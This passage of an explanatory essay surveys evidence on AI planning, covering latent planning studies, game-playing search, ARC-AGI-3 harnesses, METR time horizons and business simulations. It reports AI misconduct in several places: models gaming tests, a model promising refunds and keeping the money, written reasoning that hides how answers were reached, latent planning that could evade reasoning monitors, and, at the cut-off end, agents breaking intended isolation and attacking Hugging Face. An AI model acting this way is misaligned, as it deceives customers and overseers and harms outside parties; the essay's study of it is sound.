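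In the first task, models continued sentences in an invented grammar. The shared information was highest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that by the tenth. In the second task, models received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from the start to the goal. The shared information did not fall steadily in this task. On short routes with two points to fill in, the early computation shared more information with the second point than with the first, as it might if the model worked backwards from the goal.

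Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy that did not connect to the goal, and the three routes had no points in common. When a model wrote one correct route, its early computation shared more information with the other correct route than with the decoy. For models trained with standard next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones. The models may therefore have kept an alternative available, as a planner would. But the measure is a correlation, and nobody altered the alternative route to see whether the model's choice would change.

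The studies may disagree largely because some tasks need more foresight than others. In Sokoban and route-finding, a first step is right only if it leads to the goal, so a network that ignores later steps will often fail. A couplet needs less foresight, since common sounds have many rhymes and a writer can usually find one near the end of the line. In the counting task, the model gains nothing by working out the answer before it has finished counting.

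How a model is trained may also affect how much it plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training on text, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake does not affect the later prediction. A model trained by reward on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, which might make it more likely to learn to plan.

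### Plans in activations and plans on the page

All these language-model studies measure latent planning, but a model can also write its plan down. Asked to move a company's records to a new database, it might list ten stages, starting with a backup and ending with switching off the old system. While it works on the third stage, its activations may contain nothing about the tenth, because it can reread the list when it reaches that stage. Its latent horizon might be a few words even though its written plan covers the whole project. Builders who work from a written schedule do much the same.

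If a system writes out its reasoning, a short latent horizon is therefore no evidence that it does not plan. The short horizon could even be a reason for the system to write out more of its reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that models did little better than chance on the counting task when they had to answer immediately, so writing out the steps let them do what they could not do in a single pass.

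A written plan needs the same kind of test as a probe's result, because a model could write a plan and not follow it. Researchers could edit the plan, for example so that an old system stays on for another month, and see whether the model leaves it running. Hanna and Ameisen mention cases in the Anthropic study in which the model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer.

Latent planning matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, which is how earlier researchers caught models they had induced to scheme. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model with strong latent planning could pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in its written reasoning. They found little complex latent planning in the Qwen models, but recommend watching for it as models grow.

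### What each view can take from this

Vendrov expected training to produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics, and the separate mechanisms in the Qwen models look much like one. The Sokoban network does not contradict his main claim, because Sokoban levels resemble the random mazes he made an exception for. But it weakens his argument based on limited computation. He assumed that a network would have to compute each line of play separately, but the Sokoban network extends many paths across the board at once, using nine layers of computation per move.

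Barak and Edelman can point out that next-word prediction, a typical short-term objective, seems to produce mostly short latent horizons in ordinary text. But the route-finding models were trained on the same objective and had longer horizons, because the right next word depended on later ones. No experiment of this kind tests planning over months, so these results don't bear on Barak and Edelman's main claim about long-term strategy.

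People who expect capable systems to plan can now point to a network that learned to plan without anyone designing a planner into it, an example the human case could not provide. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately. The design still helped, since the network solved only 74% of levels after the same amount of training when Guez and colleagues replaced its grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one. Each of these networks plans for a single goal in a single game, and nobody has found in them the general-purpose search that Wentworth described, which could take in a new goal and return a plan for it.

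The language models in these studies are mostly small and openly available, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones. If Hanna and Ameisen are right about training, the growing use of reinforcement learning should lengthen latent horizons. The smaller model that Xu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning still had a short horizon, but it could write out every step. Rewarding correct answers does little to encourage silent planning when a model can plan in writing. Rewarding it for writing less as well would encourage silent planning more.

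## How much deliberation adds to what training has stored

Developers can measure how much a system gains from planning by switching the planning off. This is easy in many game-playing programs, because a trained network suggests moves and a separate search checks them. Reasoning models allow a rougher test, since users can often set how much a model thinks before it answers.

### The same player without its search

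AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go only from games against itself. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 on the Elo scale and the network alone at 3,055. A gap that large implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Without search, the network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which DeepMind rated at 3,144 with search. The network's stored skill was therefore roughly at professional level, and adding search made the program far stronger than any human player.

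A more recent experiment used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning won 81.1% to 99.6% of its games with search against the same policy without search. But a policy based on heuristics beat it in every game, both when neither side searched and when both did. A large gain from search may simply mean that the stored policy had a lot of room for improvement.

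Some programs have played long strategy games very well with no separate search. In 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players of StarCraft II. The same year, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game, although with a restricted choice of characters. The program makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a match, which lasts about 45 minutes.

Both programs had an internal memory that carried information from one decision to the next, so they may have held latent plans, as the Sokoban network does. Their results still show that developers can get good play over most of an hour without building in a planner. Training them took a huge amount of experience, though. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota, and nobody could collect anywhere near that much experience from running real companies.

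### Skill that came from a planner

Chess networks that play without searching got much of their skill from earlier searches. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, rate every legal move in each position. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15 billion ratings would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

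They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. The program plays whichever legal move the network rates highest. The largest networks played at grandmaster level against people online, with a blitz rating of 2895. Stockfish had done the looking ahead, and the networks stored the results in a form that worked well even in positions they had never seen.

Stored ratings also caused a weakness. In an overwhelmingly won position, the network might rate several moves at close to 100% and choose among them without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish take over. The ratings are chances of winning, which don't rise as a certain win gets closer, unlike the discounted values in the corridor example. A planner could separate the winning moves by looking for the one that leads to checkmate soonest.

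Stored knowledge can also cover cases where search has trouble. A fortress is a chess position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and a search may need to look very far ahead to establish that no attack will work. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) includes a position in which a network finds the only move that saves the game and correctly evaluates the result as a draw.

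Other chess networks have also learned from systems that search. The transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) learned from Stockfish 17, and a Leela Chess Zero network called BT4 learned from self-play with search. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4 plays at grandmaster level with a single pass per move, and it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

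Leela follows AlphaZero's method, in which planning and learning improve each other. As the network learns to predict the moves that the search selects, it gives the next search better suggestions to start from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in MuZero.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues tested which part of this loop matters most by removing or changing MuZero's search at different stages. In most of their environments, search helped most during training, by giving the policy better moves to imitate and producing more informative experience. Simple, shallow planning often did as well as more complex planning. When a trained agent met new situations, searching before it acted helped only slightly, and only if its model was very accurate.

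These results support the view that a system can act well without planning as it acts, but they weaken the claim that planning is unnecessary altogether. In chess, the planning took place during training, where the player learned to imitate search. OpenAI Five fits Garfinkel's claim better, because it learned from the results of its own games and had no search to imitate.

For work that has no equivalent of Stockfish, developers can collect good answers from human experts. They can also let a language model reason at length, keep the answers that prove correct, and train the model to produce similar ones with less reasoning. Either way, the resulting system may plan less because a person or an earlier version of the system did the planning.

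### Paying in advance or paying each time

Developers can choose how much compute to use in training and how much to use when the system makes a decision. Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards of different sizes. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search per move, until almost no search remained.

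Suppose the same rate applied to a commercial system that cost $1 million to train and spends 15 cents on search for each decision. Spending $10 million on training instead would cut the search needed to one cent per decision, and the extra $9 million would pay for itself after about 64 million decisions. A company that answers billions of routine questions should therefore spend more on training, while a laboratory that wants to solve one problem should put the money into search.

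The ratio surprised Jones, who had expected a little computation at the moment of choice to replace much more computation in training, because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network over all the positions it might meet. The same reasoning suggests that training will be a worse substitute for deliberation when the work is varied. If training has to cover a thousand kinds of project and the company will only ever do three of them, much of the training will go into skills the company never uses.

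### When random play is a good enough guide

The Hamrick experiments raise the question of why shallow planning so often suffices. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), which offers one answer, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues ask how far ahead an agent must look if it assumes it will act at random afterwards. Such an agent can still choose well, because a good position often remains better even when it is played badly. A chess player with an extra queen, for example, will win more often than her opponent even if both choose every later move at random.

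The earlier corridor has 1 point on the left and 10 points five moves to the right. If a player who steps right can then only keep walking, even random play always reaches the 10 points. The player can therefore find the better choice by looking one move ahead and imagining random play from there.

If each of the four positions on the way to the prize also has a side door that ends the run with nothing, a random player who has taken one step right passes all four doors only one time in 16. Ignoring the discount rate, that step seems to be worth 10/16 ≈ 0.63 points, so an agent that looks one move ahead goes left for the 1 point. An agent that looks two moves ahead plans to pass the first door, which leaves only three to chance and raises its estimate to 10/8 = 1.25 points. It therefore correctly goes right, toward a prize five moves away, after looking only two moves ahead.

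Random play also gives noisy estimates, so the agent may need to try each sequence several times. Laidlaw and colleagues combine both costs in one number,

H = k + logₐ m

where k is how many moves the agent looks ahead, m is how many random continuations it tries after each sequence of k moves, and a is the number of actions available at each move. The effective horizon is the smallest H with which this procedure has at least an even chance of finding the best way to play. With 18 actions, looking one move ahead with 18 continuations gives H = 2, as does looking two moves ahead with one continuation. Both require 18² = 324 trials for each decision.

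Laidlaw and colleagues analyzed 155 deterministic environments from standard benchmarks, many of them short versions of video games. In many of these environments, an agent could play perfectly by always picking the action that would score best on average if every later action were random. These were the environments where common reinforcement learning methods tended to succeed.

The number of possible action sequences is a poor guide to how hard a game is to learn. A ten-decision version of Seaquest, a submarine game, has about 3.6 trillion sequences, but the learning methods tested found the best play within about 4,000 steps. A ten-decision version of Skiing has only 59,049 sequences. Trying half of them one by one would take about 300,000 steps, yet two of the methods took more than 3 million and another had not succeeded after 5 million.

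A short effective horizon helps explain how a system can learn to pursue a distant reward without planning far ahead. But the effective horizon describes how hard an environment is to learn, and a trained agent may look further ahead than that horizon or not at all. The horizon is also short partly because designers often choose games that give frequent rewards. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that many popular environments do not fully test sophisticated reasoning.

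In much useful work, random later play would not show which early choices are good. If programmers pressed random keys after designing a database, a good design would be no more likely than a bad one to lead to a working product. But the later play doesn't have to be random. A language model that already writes competent code could judge a design by imagining how it would normally continue from there, and might then need to look only a little way ahead. Prior training could therefore shorten the effective horizon in the same way that it eases the problem of dead ends that Barak and Edelman described.

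### Reasoning switched off and on

Some language models can either answer directly or reason first, so stored skill and deliberation can be compared in the same network. Anthropic published such a comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Reasoning helped much more with problems the model had to work out than with questions that mostly required recall. It raised the model's score from 23% to 61% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only from 83% to 86% on general knowledge questions in many languages.

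Researchers usually study planning, which neither test measures, with puzzles. In Blocksworld, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Researchers at Arizona State University found in 2024 that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of one standard set. When they replaced the ordinary words with misleading ones but left the logic unchanged, it solved 52.8%, whereas an exact planning program would have been unaffected. On larger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview solved about 24%.

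A puzzle with a long solution can need less foresight than one with a short solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a simple rule generates all of them. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, was nearly perfect with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed an 11-move puzzle about getting three pairs of people across a river, in which most of the tempting moves lead to a dead end.

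The Apple researchers also found that reasoning didn't help on the easiest puzzles, helped on medium ones, and failed completely on the hardest. For example, no model they tested could write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs. Critics replied that models sometimes stopped because the answer would have been too long, and that some of the larger river puzzles had no solution. Failing to list 1,023 moves is also weak evidence about planning, because a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the list only 36% of the time, even if it knew the rule perfectly.

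These models are now well out of date, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since built systems that do much better on unfamiliar puzzles.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts systems into small interactive games without telling them the rules or the goal. A system has to experiment to learn what its actions do, work out the goal, and then achieve it. People can solve all the games. Because the rules are new, a system can't look up a stored answer, although general habits of exploration and puzzle-solving may still help.

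When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI score was 0.50%, R&D World reported. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the test's standard setup and 99.9% on another. The newest entries in ARC Prize's *Results*, from November 2026, list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people, not just on the share of games it finishes.

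Unfamiliar games seem to require something that static puzzles do not. ARC Prize also runs two older tests, in which a model sees a few examples of a pattern and applies it to a new case.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Sonnet and Inkling score almost the same on the first two tests but 70 points apart on the third. Part of that gap may come from the software that connected each model to the games, since such software can greatly affect scores.

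### Forgetting the plan after every move

This connecting software, called a harness, shows the model the state of the game, carries out its chosen action, and determines what the model remembers. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its recent moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record grew too long, the model also lost its oldest moves.

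Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that leaving out each company's special settings makes comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

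ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
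| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning mostly helped on the Standard harness. Going from low to high effort added 37 points, and going from high to max added another 8. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off like this as models think longer. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

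Astra's 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" does not prove that stored skill is enough for unfamiliar games, because on the Standard harness it could still write plans in its notes and read them at the next move. The test with no reasoning also cost nearly twice as much as the one with maximum reasoning, so the setting did not reduce the total computation. The extra writing or extra moves may also be why "none" beat "low", though ARC Prize gives no explanation. To measure stored skill alone, testers would have to stop the model from writing anything except its next action.

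### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes are better evidence of planning than its scores. It used its own compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they worked, and steps it had not yet taken. One note listed three changes in order: extend one mechanism, retract another, then shorten the first. This is a written plan based on a model of the game that Astra had built while playing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

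Astra's low action count also suggests that it predicts results before acting. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A system that learned each game by trial and error would waste many moves on mistakes. ARC Prize found that once the strongest models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as people do, although it had expected AI to need more exploration than people.

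In another setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code, which it used to build planners. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrol routes, and checked the predictions against what happened. Other developers have designed systems around the same idea. Tycho, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can have a separate component build a model of the game, test that model against the evidence, and plan with it. It scored 100% on the public games, although ARC Prize has not verified the result.

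This is good evidence that capable systems tend to plan in unfamiliar situations. Nobody told Astra how to represent these games, and when it could use code, it chose to write search algorithms. But it had learned from a great deal of human text and code, which contain many examples of planning. The games may also have been more familiar to Astra than to the models of March 2026. Developers can practise on 25 public demonstration games and invent more like them, though the scores reported here for Astra come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers thought Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation.

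The results are much weaker evidence about how far ahead a system needs to look. A player who has worked out the rules may need a plan of only three moves, and nobody has tested how Astra's score changes when it can plan only one, five or twenty moves ahead. The games also suit long plans unusually well, because the same action in the same position always has the same result. Once a system has the rules right, its predictions don't get worse with distance, unlike those of Jiang and colleagues' planners that had little data. The games are short, too. The people ARC Prize tested got through about nine in a 90-minute session.

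## What long tasks demand in practice

Much of the work that companies hope to give AI lasts far longer than a ten-minute game. AI systems have been finishing longer and longer tasks. People often attribute this to better planning, and they may be right, but the systems could also be making fewer mistakes, recovering from them more often, or picking up skills that the longer tasks happen to require.

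### How METR measures task length

The best-known figures come from METR, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for tasks where it has no reliable measurements. It then has a model attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time grows. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those percentages.

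METR corrects the common misunderstanding that a model with a two-hour horizon works for two hours in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has its current results. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't directly measure how far ahead a model looks, just as the gardener can weed all afternoon without planning far ahead.

METR does try to exclude tasks like weeding. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A more typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. This work requires a good memory and decisions that build on earlier ones. But an engineer can't plan repairs for faults she hasn't found yet, so she may never plan more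 than a few steps ahead.

### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

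The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months from 2024 onwards. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's new measurements, published in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

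The individual figures are less certain than the trend. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Horizons also depend on the tasks used, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR switched to the new set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would more than double or more than halve every horizon.

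### Fewer slips

The simplest explanation for longer horizons is that models make fewer mistakes per step. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the number of steps it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
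| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps. The model doesn't have to plan any further ahead to do this.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models a task that needed no planning. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the researchers told it which words to look up, and it had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn when it could reason first. Models can therefore get much better at long tasks by executing steps more reliably.

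However, models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers filled a model's record with wrong answers, it made more mistakes afterwards. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but letting the model reason before it answered largely did. So in a system that doesn't reason before answering, one mistake can make the next more likely.

### Does every hour carry the same risk?

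Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied a version of the slip explanation to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay. It predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% of the 50% horizon, and that doubling a task's length will square the chance of success. Ord thought METR's early results fitted this fairly well. He also noticed that human success seemed to fall more slowly on long tasks, and suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes.

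Mythos Preview fits less well. A 50% horizon of 16 hours predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, and a longer 50% horizon would predict a longer 80% one. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours, which is still below the prediction. This is only a rough test, because METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve and the 50% figure is at the limit of what its tasks can measure.

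In real work at OpenAI, agents also succeed at longer tasks more often than the formula predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant, the second figure would be about 0.46², or 21%. In March, the two figures were 23% and 13%, and the formula would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks.

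A likely reason is that some kinds of work are much harder for AI than others, whatever their length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Suppose a model never fails at half of its tasks and has a half-life of five hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at 3.7 hours but is still 55% at 16 hours. These figures are close to those for Mythos Preview, even though the risk of failure per hour is constant within each kind of work.

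METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its risk of failure per minute had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded in between 40% and 63% of its attempts at each one. With six attempts per task, it would then have got the same result every time on no more than about 7% of the tasks.

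The tasks that GPT-5 always failed probably contained something it couldn't do. A model that learns to do that part will have a longer horizon, even if it makes as many random mistakes as before and is no better at recovering from them. New skills are therefore a third explanation for the trend, alongside fewer random mistakes and better recovery.

### Recovering from mistakes

If Soares's argument is right, systems that do well at long tasks will be good at returning to their aim after a setback. The length of the tasks they complete can't confirm this, because repairing a mistake affects that length in the same way as avoiding one. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then ruin the task, so it has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task. A model that makes mistakes on 0.1% of its steps and repairs none has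 the same chance.

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools. They also sorted a small number of failed attempts by cause. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, released a year later, did so in 2 of 32.

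This suggests that recovery improved. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is hard to interpret because o1 could do more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

Tasks with no legitimate solution separate the two explanations more clearly. A system that merely makes few mistakes will still fail them. If it looks for another way to get a passing score, it is doing more than avoiding mistakes. METR (2026) saw behaviour of this kind in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol made more attempts to cheat than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The model exploited faults in the tests or used strategies that the task had ruled out. Its measured horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that one number could not summarise it.

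A model may cheat because it is easier than doing the work, so cheating doesn't show that the model is trying to get round an obstacle. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Still, cheating shows how a model might become more persistent without becoming more useful, if it keeps pursuing a high score instead of doing the work.

### Work that is hard to check

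METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a program can usually score the results. They are self-contained, so a newcomer can do them without knowing a project's history. Much of the work in a company is messier. METR says its horizons are closer to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in the time. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

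Naam argues that horizons for real work are therefore much shorter. Using figures published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that METR's measure would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

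Some of this gap comes from the people used for comparison. A researcher who knows a project well may do in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer three hours, so the same job counts as a much shorter task at OpenAI than it would at METR. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four for the messiness of the work and any other differences.

The November update includes some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

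These results fit Barak and Edelman's distinction between work that people can check early and work that they can only check late. A choice of research direction can only be checked late, so developers have trouble training models to make it well. But neither of METR's two judgement tasks is long, so the models' poor results don't show that the models fail to plan far enough ahead. A person may judge an argument well because she has good taste, without any planning.

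### Running a shop

Barak and Edelman doubted that an AI chief executive would do much better than people with good AI advisers. Researchers have begun testing AI in business by putting models in charge of very small companies, most of them simulated.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The models had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but a full run takes thousands of small decisions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. In its worst run, however, Claude sold nothing and ended with less than the initial $500.

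Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. For example, a model might wrongly assume a delivery had arrived, try to stock the machine, and then lose track of the business. Models rarely recovered from these collapses. The collapses didn't tend to begin when a model's working memory filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

This is better evidence for the importance of recovery than METR's horizons, because the original mistakes were small. A shopkeeper who went to unpack a delivery and found nothing there would wait a day and look again. The models could have avoided ruin without a long-term strategy by noticing that their assumptions were wrong and carrying on with the same job.

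Andon Labs later released a harder version that simulates a full year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year with about $8,000, up from a previous best of about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so these amounts are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it sometimes promised customers refunds and then kept the money.

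Anthropic tried something similar with a real shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. A version of Claude ran it for about a month and lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second trial with newer models, the shop did much better. Anthropic had also added another AI as chief executive to set targets and keep the shopkeeper disciplined, but it helped little. Making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

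Barak and Edelman would expect this kind of result, but running a snack shop requires very little strategy. The simulated business has the same weakness as a test. An owner can do well by finding a cheap supplier, haggling and keeping the machine full, and she can correct mistakes in any of these within a few days. None of these tests includes a rival who takes five years to overtake her, or an investment that loses money for most of a decade.

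They also don't compare an AI working alone with people who can ask the same AI for advice, which is the comparison that matters most to Barak and Edelman's claim. If the AI working alone earned more, researchers would still need to find out whether it had the better strategy or just answered email faster.

### Whether failures become more random

If AI systems are acquiring aims that they pursue through every setback, we might expect their failures to look systematic, because a system with a slightly wrong aim should keep arriving at the same wrong result. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail in this way or closer to randomly.

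Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task repeatedly and split the error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has only bias, while one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has only variance, because its average is right. If a model answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half, bias and variance contribute equally to its error. They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its incoherence.

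Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, and the researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

The first finding is surprising because a steady pull towards the wrong target should make long failures more coherent. A walker trying to follow a straight line in fog might drift 1 centimetre to the left with each step on average and also sway at random by about 3 centimetres. After one step, almost all of her squared error comes from the swaying. After nine steps, the drift and the swaying contribute equally, and after 81 steps, the drift accounts for 90% of the error, because the random sways partly cancel out while the drift keeps adding up.

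The models' failures instead became more random as their reasoning got longer. Small mistakes may grow, as they did in the vending-machine runs, so that two attempts that begin almost identically end very differently. The models may also reason for longer when a task confuses them, in which case the confusion causes both the longer reasoning and the randomness.

The result counts against the idea that today's failures on long tasks usually come from a model steadily pursuing the wrong aim. It is weaker evidence against Soares, because his claim concerns systems that succeed at long tasks. When an attempt ends in confusion, the system has failed to return to the target, and he would expect such failures to become rarer as systems improve. Incoherence is also the share of error that is random, so it doesn't show how much error there is. If a model's failures fell from 40% of attempts to 1%,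 the remaining failures could be more random than before, or include a few that were very systematic.

### The July incident at Hugging Face

A striking example of AI agents pursuing an aim for days came from an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

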